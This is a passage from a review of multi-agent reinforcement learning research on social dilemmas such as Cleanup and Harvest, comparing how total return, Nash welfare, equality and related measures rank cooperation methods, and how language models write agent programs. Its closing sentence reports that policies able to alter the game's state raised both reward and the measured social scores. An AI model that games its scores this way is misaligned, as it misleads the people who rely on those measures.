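The most detailed evidence comes from Mohamed and colleagues, who reported several measures for each method and tuned each method twice, once for total return and once for Nash welfare. They studied whether agents can learn to cooperate without seeing one another's rewards. Methods such as inequity aversion normally need those rewards, which are usually unavailable outside a simulator. They instead had each agent learn to predict its own rewards, then use the same predictor to estimate others' rewards from what it sees them do. An agent that has learned that an apple is worth 1 to itself assumes it is worth 1 to its neighbour.

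They compared selfish learners with agents that had one of three social preferences: inequity aversion, social value orientation or benevolence. Social value orientation here is a weighted sum of an agent's own outcome and the others' average. A benevolent agent gains when the others' average outcome improves.

Each preference can use the others' true rewards or the agent's estimates of them. The agent can add the preference to its own reward, or it can leave its reward unchanged and give its actions more or less credit depending on how the others did. The "credit for others' gains" method in the earlier comparison of group sizes applies benevolence in the second way. A further variant adds a look-ahead, the reward the agent expects the other to earn from the other's present position. Without it, an agent that is cleaning the river seems to be falling behind, even though apples are about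 to grow for it.

The games were Escape Room, Cleanup and Harvest. Mohamed and colleagues tried many settings for each method and chose among them using only three tuning seeds, then trained from scratch with the chosen settings on eight new seeds. They averaged each agent's return over many episodes at the end of training before calculating the lowest return and Nash welfare, so that agents that took turns at a job that lowered their own return would not look unequal.

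### Cleanup with five agents

These are the results on the new seeds, with 95 per cent intervals, for settings chosen by total return:

| Method | Total | Lowest return | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence, true rewards | 1,530 ± 289 | 0 | 70 ± 34 |
| Benevolence, estimates in reward | 1,512 ± 140 | 0 | 85 ± 30 |
| Social value orientation, true rewards | 1,405 ± 316 | 5 ± 13 | 65 ± 38 |
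| Social value orientation, estimates in reward | 1,357 ± 192 | 0 | 72 ± 32 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates in reward with look-ahead | 1,353 ± 93 | 252 ± 23 | 270 ± 19 |
| Benevolence, estimates as credit | 1,286 ± 141 | 83 ± 17 | 214 ± 15 |
| Social value orientation, estimates as credit | 1,205 ± 39 | 84 ± 13 | 210 ± 9 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 ± 107 | 96 ± 18 | 178 ± 21 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates as credit | 590 ± 188 | 40 ± 33 | 102 ± 39 |
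| Selfish | 248 ± 198 | 5 ± 5 | 37 ± 30 |

The four methods with the highest totals come sixth to ninth out of ten on Nash welfare, ahead of only the selfish learners.

Benevolence with true rewards collected the most apples, but its poorest agent earned nothing throughout training. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. Longer training seems unlikely to have helped, because the poorest agent's return levelled off near zero within the first 2 million of 5 million steps, both in this method and in three others that Mohamed and colleagues plotted.

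Agents using inequity aversion with look-ahead collected about 12 per cent fewer apples and divided them almost equally, so their Nash welfare of 270 is almost the same as their average return. The two poorest agents did 51 per cent of the cleaning, compared with an equal share of 40 per cent. On average, the poorest agent earned about as much as an entire group of selfish learners.

The comparison is more lopsided when the intervals are considered alongside the averages. The more productive method's interval runs from 1,241 to 1,819 apples and contains the fairer method's entire interval, so the results from eight seeds don't establish that the fairer method collects fewer apples. The gap in Nash welfare is about 200 points, which is far too large to be explained by the width of the intervals.

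A ranking on any measure applies only to the version of the game that produced it. When each agent could see only a 15-by-15 window of the map, the fairer method, inequity aversion with look-ahead, earned nothing in Cleanup, while benevolence with estimates as credit still collected about 1,280 apples. Giving the agents a memory raised the fairer method's total to about 400. The look-ahead was the main cause of the failure, since adding it to agents with true rewards also ruined their cooperation.

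### Three measures, three winners

With seven agents, Mohamed and colleagues list the average return of every agent from the highest earner to the lowest. They don't report equality, but it can be calculated from those lists:

| | Benevolence, true rewards | Benevolence, estimates as credit | Inequity aversion, estimates in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | 568, 555, 545, 541, 401, 0, 0 | 426, 409, 383, 352, 285, 64, 34 | 178, 166, 162, 155, 150, 142, 116 |
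| Total | 2,609 | 1,953 | 1,069 |
| Nash welfare | 80 | 199 | 151 |
| Lowest return | 0 | 34 | 116 |
| Equality, 2N version | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Total times equality | 1,764 | 1,392 | 999 |

The method in the first column ranks best on total return, the second on Nash welfare, and the third on lowest return and equality. The first also ranks best on total return multiplied by equality, although two of its seven agents, the cleaners, got nothing. A researcher who used that product to guard against unfairness would therefore still have chosen the first method.

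The third column isn't clearly the best either. Five of the seven agents in the second column earned more than anyone in the third, and the other two earned considerably less than anyone there. Choosing between these columns means deciding how many apples for the five are worth one apple for the two. In the alpha-fair family, α makes that decision explicit.

### Tuning for total return or Nash welfare

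Most training methods have settings to tune, such as the weight on a social preference, and the measure used for tuning can favour one method over another. Mohamed and colleagues compared 108 candidate settings across all the methods, with five agents in Cleanup. The setting with the highest total return used social value orientation with true rewards, while the one with the highest Nash welfare used inequity aversion with look-ahead. On new seeds, the first collected 1,405 apples and the second 1,353, a difference of 4 per cent, but the first scored 65 on Nash welfare and the second 270.

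With three and seven agents, tuning for total return again selected a method with true rewards, and tuning for Nash welfare again selected one with estimates. The three-agent results on the new seeds weaken the case that estimated rewards make agents fairer. Benevolence with estimates as credit, the method selected by tuning for Nash welfare, scored 246, while inequity aversion with true rewards scored 265. With five agents, benevolence with estimates in the reward left its poorest agent with nothing, so estimates do not guarantee fairness there either. The evidence that the two measures favour different methods is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why.

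For most of the settings that Mohamed and colleagues tried, Nash welfare rose with total return, because hardly any agents ate in unproductive groups. Above about 800 apples with three agents, or 1,000 with five, some settings raised both measures, while others produced more apples but left some agents with little. The choice of measure therefore matters most among methods that already work, which are the ones researchers most want to rank.

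The measures also agreed more often within a method than between methods. When Mohamed and colleagues tuned one method at a time, total return and Nash welfare led to different settings in 18 of 63 cases in Cleanup and 15 of 126 in Escape Room. Tuning each method for total return and then reporting Nash welfare would therefore often have given the same result as tuning for Nash welfare, though a reader can't know this without seeing both results.

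Where the settings did differ, the results could be surprising. These are the figures for social value orientation with true rewards in the five-agent Cleanup:

| Tuned for | Total | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Total return | 1,405 ± 316 | 65 ± 38 |
| Nash welfare | 1,710 ± 499 | 61 ± 27 |

Each setting did better on the measure it was not tuned for, probably by chance, because there were only three tuning seeds and the intervals overlap heavily. Mohamed and colleagues kept the setting they had chosen using the tuning seeds, although the other proved more productive. Switching after seeing the new results would have made those results part of the tuning.

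### Harvest and a control that ignores others

Mohamed and colleagues reported results for a *self-scaling control* in the seven-agent Harvest. This control adds a multiple of an agent's own recent rewards to its training reward and uses no information about other agents. If a social preference does no better than this control, its success may come from the change in reward scale rather than from concern for others.

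| Method | Total | Sustainability | Nash welfare | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social value orientation, true rewards | 744 ± 128 | 349 ± 56 | 27 ± 13 | 3 ± 8 |
| Benevolence, true rewards | 657 ± 86 | 195 ± 55 | 6 ± 2 | 1 ± 1 |
| Benevolence, estimates as credit | 416 ± 86 | 195 ± 44 | 36 ± 4 | 9 ± 4 |
| Self-scaling control | 302 ± 64 | 108 ± 47 | 42 ± 7 | 31 ± 2 |
| Selfish | 211 ± 2 | 46 ± 1 | 30 ± 0.2 | 28 ± 1 |

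In Harvest, the control had the highest Nash welfare and the highest minimum return of any method. Mohamed and colleagues therefore warn against reading a high Nash welfare in that game as evidence of cooperation.

That warning concerns only the cause of the result. The control's group still ate more than the selfish group, and its poorest agent was slightly better off. Someone who only wants the orchard to feed everybody could reasonably call the control the best method in the table, but its score is a reason to distrust the measure as evidence that agents have learned to care about others.

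Benevolence illustrates the opposite problem. With true rewards, benevolent agents together earned three times as much as selfish ones, and their average eating time was about four times as late in the episode, but one agent collected about 560 of the 657 apples. With estimates instead of true rewards, the total was lower and more evenly divided, yet the poorest agent still earned less than a third of what the poorest selfish agent did. Sustainability was 195 in both cases, so it did not show that one agent took most of the apples in the first.

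Tuning for Nash welfare could also remove the benefit of a method. When tuned for total return, inequity aversion with look-ahead earned 271, with a Nash welfare of 15 and a lowest return near zero. When tuned for Nash welfare, it earned 209, with a Nash welfare of 30 and a lowest return of 27. The second set of figures is almost identical to the selfish learners' results, because tuning had selected a setting at which the method had almost no effect.

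Tuning for total return also failed here. It selected benevolence with estimates in the reward, which did well on the tuning seeds but lost so much to fines on the new ones that it averaged −1,604 ± 4,721. The setting chosen for Nash welfare earned 214 ± 2. The fairness measure therefore selected the setting with the higher average return, although that setting was again hardly better than selfish learning.

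### Sharing the lever in Escape Room

In the five-agent Escape Room, the best result needs three agents at the lever and two at the door. Under every method that solved the game, the agents settled into fixed roles, with the same three taking the penalty for pulling the lever in every episode. The group's total return would be 17 per episode even if the agents took turns, so it can't distinguish the two patterns.

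Mohamed and colleagues tried to spread the burden among agents with a *standing ledger*. Each agent keeps a record of what everyone has earned in past episodes, and during training its own gains count for less if it has been ahead. They switched the ledger on only after some agent had started to earn. When it was active from the start, it reduced the weight of the first successful agent's gains, and cooperation never formed.

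| | Total | Lowest return | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish learners | −0.3 | −0.25 | 4.95 |
| Inequity aversion, fixed roles | 17.0 | −1 | 6.96 |
| Inequity aversion with ledger | 13.1 | 1.27 | 7.50 |

With the ledger, every agent earned a positive return in all eight runs, and each left through the door in at least a quarter of episodes. However, the ledger reduced output by about a quarter. Across all the configurations with a ledger, groups achieved between 69 and 80 per cent of the optimum.

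The measures rank these rows in three different ways. Total return ranks fixed roles first, while Nash welfare ranks the ledger first and fixed roles second. Lowest return also ranks the ledger first, but it places the selfish learners above the group that reached the optimum, because the selfish learners almost never opened the door and so none of them lost much.

Sharing the cost need not have reduced output. If the agents had rotated perfectly, the group would still have earned 17 per episode, or 3.4 per agent on average. They lost the missing quarter because they chose independently. With the ledger, each agent pulled the lever at the first step with probability 0.35, and the chance that exactly three of five do so is

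10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² = 0.18

which matches the share that Mohamed and colleagues observed. When too few pulled, the door stayed shut, and when too many pulled, some paid for nothing. Giving all the agents one accurate, shared record of past returns barely helped, since the agents still had no way to agree on whose turn it was. The lower total therefore measures a failure to coordinate, and a reader who took it as the unavoidable price of fairness would overestimate that price.

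The ledger did not help in Cleanup. Of 24 settings tested with benevolence and estimates as credit, the best raised Nash welfare from 227 to 249 on the tuning seeds, which was within the variation between seeds. The four strongest settings cut the total from 1,551 to between 481 and 830 without helping the poorest agent.

### Apples worth double to some agents

In another version of the five-agent Cleanup, Mohamed and colleagues kept the earlier settings but made each apple worth 2 to two agents and 1 to the other three. Agents that infer others' rewards from their own estimate those rewards incorrectly in this version, because they assume an apple is worth the same to everyone.

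Their methods still left the poorest agent better off than the corresponding methods with true rewards: 101 compared with 1 for benevolence, 121 compared with 16 for social value orientation, and 224 compared with 117 for inequity aversion. With every method, even those where agents could see the true rewards, the two high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others and so earned about twice as much.

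It isn't clear that they should have. Suppose the group has 800 apples however it divides them. Three divisions each come out best on a different measure (the numbers are invented):

| Apples for each high-value agent | Apples for each other agent | Total | Nash welfare | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 160 | 160 | 1,120 | 211 | 160 |
| 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |

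Maximizing total return gives all the apples to the agents that value them most. Maximizing Nash welfare divides the apples equally, because the best division under this measure doesn't depend on the units of each agent's rewards. Maximizing the lowest return, or equality, gives twice as many apples to the agents that value them less, so that all agents get the same reward. The real agents came closest to the equal division of apples, although they weren't trained to reach it.

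### Peer payments under changing rewards

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* compares its own method, DRIVE, with MATE, whose tokens have a fixed size, and with LIO (Learning to Incentivise Others). Twelve agents played Harvest while the reward scale grew steadily, decayed, jumped in steps, or rose and fell with shrinking swings. Each method had 20 runs.

The main results for Harvest use sustainability. When the rewards stayed constant, DRIVE and MATE did best, with MATE slightly ahead. The table shows what happened when they changed:

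| Change in rewards | MATE's sustainability | More peaceful than DRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | Held up | MATE |
| Decay | Fell significantly | MATE and LIO |
| Jumps | Fell significantly | Neither |
| Shrinking swings | Fell significantly | MATE and LIO |

The methods rank differently on sustainability than on peace. LIO's sustainability deteriorated, but LIO was more peaceful than DRIVE in two of the four cases. DRIVE stayed stable on all four usual measures except under the shrinking swings, where it dipped and then recovered.

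When rewards jumped, MATE's sustainability fell significantly but its equality did not change significantly, so reporting equality alone would have hidden the drop. The paper plots total return and equality, but its text does not rank the methods on either, so its clearest conflict between measures is between sustainability and peace.

The researchers calculated all four measures from the original rewards, and this choice matters as much as the choice of measure. By the end of training, steady growth had multiplied every reward by five, and decay had reduced rewards to about 2 per cent of their original size. Totals calculated from the altered rewards would therefore have differed by a factor of more than 250 for identical behaviour. The sustainability measure could also have been wrong. Agents in this game lose 0.01 at each step, and the shrinking swings also added 0.001 to every reward.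 When the swings brought the scale close to zero, even a step without an apple would have given a positive reward and counted as a harvest.

### When the measures agree

Sometimes the choice of measure matters little because one method does well on all of them. Guo and colleagues plotted the average return of each language-model team in OpenSocialJax against its Gini coefficient. Claude Opus 5.5's teams had the highest return in both games and one of the most even distributions.

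Their other results still show why both measures are needed. In the Cleanup variant, GPT-6-Sol's teams divided their returns as evenly as Claude Opus 5.5's but earned much less, so equality alone would have made the two models look equally successful. The teams with the lowest returns were also the most unequal, though Guo and colleagues caution that the Gini coefficient is less reliable when agents eat few apples. If a team eats only five, each apple is a fifth of the total. Each model also played only three map-and-rule combinations per game.

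The measures probably agree more often when the models differ greatly in skill, because a team that can't work out how to clean the river has few apples to divide well or badly. In Mohamed and colleagues' Cleanup settings, total return and Nash welfare also rose together until groups became productive.

### When to stop training

When training stops, or which point in it is reported, can also change how methods rank. In Wu's Harvest experiment, agents that shared their opinions of one another with the whole group improved more slowly than the other agents with reputations, and overtook them only after about 5,000 episodes. A shorter experiment would have ranked a different method first on return, and would not have shown that the most productive method was also the least equal.

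Reporting a method's best result instead of its last also makes methods that collapse look better. Wu's agents without reputations would be judged by their early peak, even though their return later declined. If researchers save the version of the agents with the highest total return, that choice also affects every other measure they report, including equality and peace.

Mohamed and colleagues doubled the training time for Harvest agents with memory and a limited view, from 7 to 14 million steps. The results of their own methods hardly changed, while benevolence with true rewards improved on both total return and Nash welfare. One setting of benevolence left the poorest agent better off than any of their own methods did, the reverse of most of their other results.

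### Reading a paper that reports only total return

A group's total reward and its size together set an upper limit on what the poorest agent earned, because that agent can't have earned more than the average. In the five-agent Cleanup, the selfish learners collected 248 apples in total, so their poorest agent earned at most 50. No division of those apples could match the 252 that the poorest agent earned under inequity aversion with look-ahead. A low total can therefore rule a method out on fairness grounds too, but a high total is much less informative about fairness. In a group that collected 1,530 apples, the poorest agent earned 0, although an equal split would have given it 306.

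Each agent's return in every run is the most useful data to ask for, along with a record of who did unpaid work such as cleaning. If agents can fine one another, the number of apples eaten should appear beside the total return, since fines hid much of the gain from inequity aversion in Hughes and colleagues' Harvest experiments.

The ranking of methods can also depend on which measure the researchers used to choose the settings, and on whether they tuned the competing methods in the same way. A comparison can be unfair if one method's settings were chosen to maximise total return and another's were copied unchanged from an older paper that used a different map. The final results should not include the seeds used for tuning.

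Claims about cooperation also need a control that rescales an agent's own reward without using any information about others, to show how much of an improvement is unrelated to social preferences. In games where one role earns less reward, averaging each agent's returns over many episodes shows whether agents took turns in it.

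## What happens when the measures are used to train or steer agents

Besides scoring finished agents with a measure, researchers can train agents to maximise it or show it to whoever designs the agents' behaviour. In several experiments, groups that pursued equality as well as output collected more than groups trained purely for output, although the added goal might be expected to reduce what they collect. To interpret those results, we need to know how much the groups trained purely for output could have collected.

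### Real trade-offs and failed training

Suppose two agents play a version of Cleanup in which apples grow only while one of them is at the river. The other eats an apple every two steps. If they keep these roles for a 1,000-step episode, the eater gets 500 apples and the cleaner gets none. If they swap places halfway, and nobody eats during the 20 steps it takes to walk across, they get 250 and 240. The split is then nearly equal, and the group gets 10 fewer apples, a loss of 2 per cent. If they swap every 50 steps, they spend 380 steps walking and eat only 310 apples between them.

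This is a true trade-off because it compares the best a group can do with and without equality within an episode. An experiment instead compares the outcomes that two training methods happened to reach. A group that has learned badly can be both unproductive and unequal, and a different objective may then improve both productivity and equality.

If agents trained to maximise their group's total reward collect less in total than another group does in the same game, their training has failed to find the maximum, since no group can exceed it.

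In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues varied how much each agent counts another agent's reward relative to its own. At a weight of 0 it cares only about itself, and at a weight of 1 it maximises the group's total. The table shows the average returns for three of the games:

| Weight on another's reward | Cleanup | Open Harvest | Gift Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67 | 105 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 | 70 | 184 |
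| 0.5 | 1,780 | 283 | 299 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 | 393 | 342 |
| 1 | 970 | 420 | 505 |

In Harvest and Gift Refinement, agents trained on the total reward earned the highest total. But training on the total did not maximise it in Cleanup, where agents earned little more than half of what they earned at a weight of 0.5. Similarly, in the two-agent Cleanup in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, agents trained on the average reward earned less than agents that also valued equality.

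Guo and colleagues attribute the shortfall in Cleanup to the difficulty of learning from a shared reward. Garrido-Merchán notes that a common payoff makes the group's goal unambiguous, but it is still hard to get separate learners to settle on the same optimum.

### Training on the sum of log returns

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) compared two shared objectives in Cleanup with seven agents. One was the sum of the agents' expected returns, and the other was the sum of the logarithms of those returns, which ranks outcomes in the same order as Nash welfare.

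The logarithm changes what each agent learns from. At every update, the algorithm estimates each agent's advantage, A_j, which is how much better agent j is likely to do after a particular action than it would on average. An agent trained on the plain sum adds up everyone's advantages. An agent trained on the sum of logs first divides each one by that agent's expected return, V_j:

A_1/V_1 + A_2/V_2 + … + A_N/V_N

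As with Nash welfare, an extra apple therefore counts for more when it goes to an agent that expects few.

By the end of training, the group with the log objective ate about 120 apples per episode, divided fairly evenly among all seven agents. The group trained on the plain sum levelled off near 40. Only two of its agents had learned to harvest, while the others cleaned the river or did nothing. The group's Gini coefficient was near 0.8. If the two harvesters had eaten equal amounts, it would have been 5/7, or 0.71, so one of them probably ate much more than the other.

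The second group was trained to maximise the total but collected only 40 apples when 120 was clearly attainable, so its training failed. The result shows that the log objective was easier to learn from in this experiment. It doesn't show that the most productive possible group would be fair.

#### Why the plain sum may have failed

Xu and colleagues suggest that a shared sum of rewards makes it hard to tell which agent's action earned what. An agent that idles by the river receives a reward whenever a harvester eats, so its training signal contains little evidence that it should pick apples itself. The agents then get stuck in the roles they fell into early on. The log objective gives less weight to the rewards of well-fed agents, so an agent that has eaten little can more easily detect the effect of picking an apple, and it keeps exploring.

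A second experiment fits this explanation. Xu and colleagues kept the log objective but varied the weight each agent gave to the others' log returns relative to its own. With their main algorithm, a weight of 0.7 gave the most apples. A weight of 1, which makes the objective fully shared, was worst on both total and equality. A weight of 0.2 also reduced the harvest, because agents had less reason to clean.

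The fully shared version thus almost certainly did worse *on its own objective* than a version with some self-interest, since a larger and more even harvest normally has a higher sum of logs. SocialJax's Cleanup results also peak at an intermediate weight. Some self-interest apparently helps because it ties an agent's reward to its own actions.

The log objective can also change the incentives themselves. For one-shot dilemmas, Xu and colleagues calculate how much weight a player must give to the other's log payoff before mutual cooperation becomes stable:

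weight ≥ log(T/R) / log(R/S)

Here R is the payoff when both cooperate, T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S is the payoff for being the only cooperator. Adding 1 to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma described at the start gives R = 4, T = 5 and S = 1. The threshold is then log(5/4)/log(4), or 0.16, compared with (5 − 4)/(4 − 1), or 0.33, for plain payoffs. Players need less concern for each other under the log objective because it gives the drop from 4 to 1 more weight relative to the gain from 4 to 5.

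Without the added 1, the exploited player gets 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so any concern for others prevents defection. Nash welfare is oversensitive to zero in the same way. The thresholds can't explain the gap between 120 apples and 40, because both groups in that comparison gave others' outcomes a weight of 1, well above either threshold in this example.

#### How far the result can be trusted

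The experiment was small. Xu and colleagues limited episodes to 100 steps so that agents starting near the apples would have an advantage. Training lasted 300,000 steps, compared with 5 million in the five-agent Cleanup experiment of Mohamed and colleagues. The bands around the published curves show the range within a moving window, not how much the result would vary between separately trained groups.

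Xu and colleagues suggest testing the plain sum with more recent algorithms. They also say that apples regrew too quickly for seven agents to put much pressure on the supply. Scarcer apples would be a harder test, because an apple taken by one agent would be more likely to leave fewer for the others.

### A stronger baseline

*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*, which the same team released in June 2026, uses stronger baselines in Harvest and Cleanup. The baselines, HATRPO and HAPPO, also maximise the plain sum, but they update the agents one at a time in random order, and each update accounts for the earlier ones. The fair versions replace the sum with the alpha-fair score described earlier, with α set to 0.5, 1 or 1.5. Episodes last 500 steps.

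The advantage in output was much smaller this time. In Harvest, the fair versions seemed to eat slightly more than their baselines and divided the apples more evenly. In Cleanup they were again more equal, but the paper calls their efficiency advantage "minimal". The team's earlier log method seemed to do better there than the new ones.

The baselines had less room for improvement. In Harvest, agents learned to keep apples on the map until the last step regardless of the training method. In Cleanup, they all settled at roughly 200 cleaning actions per episode. The agents trained on the plain sum had therefore learned both restraint and cleaning, unlike the idle agents in the February experiment.

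The advantage shrank from threefold to slight once the baseline improved, as we would expect if the original gap came mostly from poor learning. The episodes were also five times as long, so the evidence isn't conclusive. Still, neither study found that equality reduced output by much. A trade-off between equality and output may be easier to see in groups that already produce a lot. Mohamed and colleagues found that their most productive settings often left one agent with almost nothing.

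#### Too much weight on the worst-off agent

During tuning, performance fell significantly when α was above 1. In Cleanup, the fair version of HAPPO with α = 1.5 had steep drops in performance during training.

The cause lies in the weights. The alpha-fair objective multiplies each agent's advantage by

1 / (V_j + ν)^α

where ν is a small constant, set to 0.1 in these experiments. Suppose one agent expects 40 apples and another expects none. The second agent's advantage then gets about 20 times the first's weight at α = 0.5, about 400 times at α = 1, and about 8,000 times at α = 1.5. Nearly all of the training signal now depends on one agent, which may simply not have learned to play yet. If that agent explores badly, everyone's updates become erratic.

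In this case, the group collects less because its training has become unstable, not because a fairer outcome requires a smaller total. The researchers report that smaller updates partly solve the problem.

#### Switching between two objectives

Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, also warn that too much emphasis on fairness can hinder learning. They argue that training on the collective return puts too little emphasis on fairness, because it encourages some Cleanup agents to clean all the time.

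The method has each agent calculate two changes to its policy, one that would raise its own return and one that would raise the group's average. If the changes are compatible, the agent combines them. If they conflict, it makes the change that would raise whichever return is currently lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other. A cleaner that earns less than average therefore learns to raise its own return without reducing the group's, while a harvester that earns more than average learns to raise the group's return without reducing its own.

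Kim and Sycara prove that every agent's return converges to the group average if conflicts keep arising and certain technical conditions hold. The returns therefore become equal, but their average could still be well below the best possible one.

### Showing the measures to a language model

A measure can also influence agents without being their objective. Gallego asked language models to write the programs that control ten agents in Gathering and Cleanup. All ten agents run the same program, which can give them different jobs based on their identity numbers. The model writes a first version, then revises it three times, each time after seeing how the previous version did.

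With one kind of feedback, the model saw its previous program and the average reward per agent. With the other, it also saw total return, equality, sustainability and peace, each with a short description. The instructions were to maximise reward in both cases, so the four measures were extra information and not targets. The table gives the averages, with the lowest and highest values of U in brackets:

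| Game and model | Feedback | U | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reward only | 1.79 (1.16 to 2.57) | 0.13 | 386 |
| | Reward and measures | 2.75 (1.44 to 3.49) | 0.54 | 433 |
| Cleanup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Reward only | 1.14 (1.04 to 1.32) | −0.47 | 233 |
| | Reward and measures | 1.37 (1.16 to 1.73) | 0.09 | 295 |
| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reward only | 4.58 (4.48 to 4.63) | 0.97 | 503 |
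| | Reward and measures | 4.59 (4.50 to 4.65) | 0.97 | 503 |
| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Reward only | 3.47 (3.39 to 3.56) | 0.72 | 403 |
| | Reward and measures | 3.53 (1.60 to 4.58) | 0.84 | 453 |

In Cleanup, seeing the measures raised Gemini's total return by 54 per cent and Claude's by 20 per cent, and both models' programs also divided the return more equally among the agents. In Gathering, total return barely changed with either model.

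#### Too little cleaning or too much

Gallego explains the gain in Cleanup by what he calls feedback aliasing. Too few cleaners and too many can earn the same reward, so a model given only the reward can't determine whether to add or remove cleaners.

Low sustainability suggests that too few agents are cleaning, and low equality suggests that too many are. The results for a simple program that walks to the nearest apple and never cleans fit this explanation. Its sustainability is only 16, but its equality is 0.61, which is higher than the average for any of the language models' programs.

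The models' programs also differed in ways consistent with this. In one program written with reward-only feedback, only four of the ten agents could ever clean, and each started cleaning at a fixed level of pollution. When given the measures, the model wrote a schedule that assigned more agents to clean the river as pollution rose.

But that second program also sent each cleaner to the position from which its beam would remove the most waste, whereas the reward-only program just chose the best direction from where the agent already stood. Better aim makes each cleaner more effective however many there are, so confusion about the number of cleaners can't be the whole explanation.

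According to Gallego, little changed in Gathering because the reward alone already shows which way to improve. A simpler explanation for Gemini is that its programs were already collecting nearly all the apples the map can supply. Claude's programs had more room to improve but on average hardly did, so their results are better evidence for his explanation.

The descriptions might also have helped by themselves. They mention fairness and preserving resources, and the one for peace adds that cleaning doesn't count as aggression. Giving a model the descriptions without the scores, or with scores from another program, would show how much of the gain came from the scores.

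These results come from three independent runs for each combination of game, model and feedback. Gallego tested every program on five seeds, but each average still covers only three separate attempts at writing a program. In Cleanup, Gemini's ranges with and without the measures overlap considerably. In Gathering, Claude's worst result with the measures was 1.60, less than half its worst result without them, so the extra feedback did not help reliably.

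High scores don't prove that the agents behaved well. In one test, Gallego found that policies able to alter the game's state could raise both the reward and the measured social scores.
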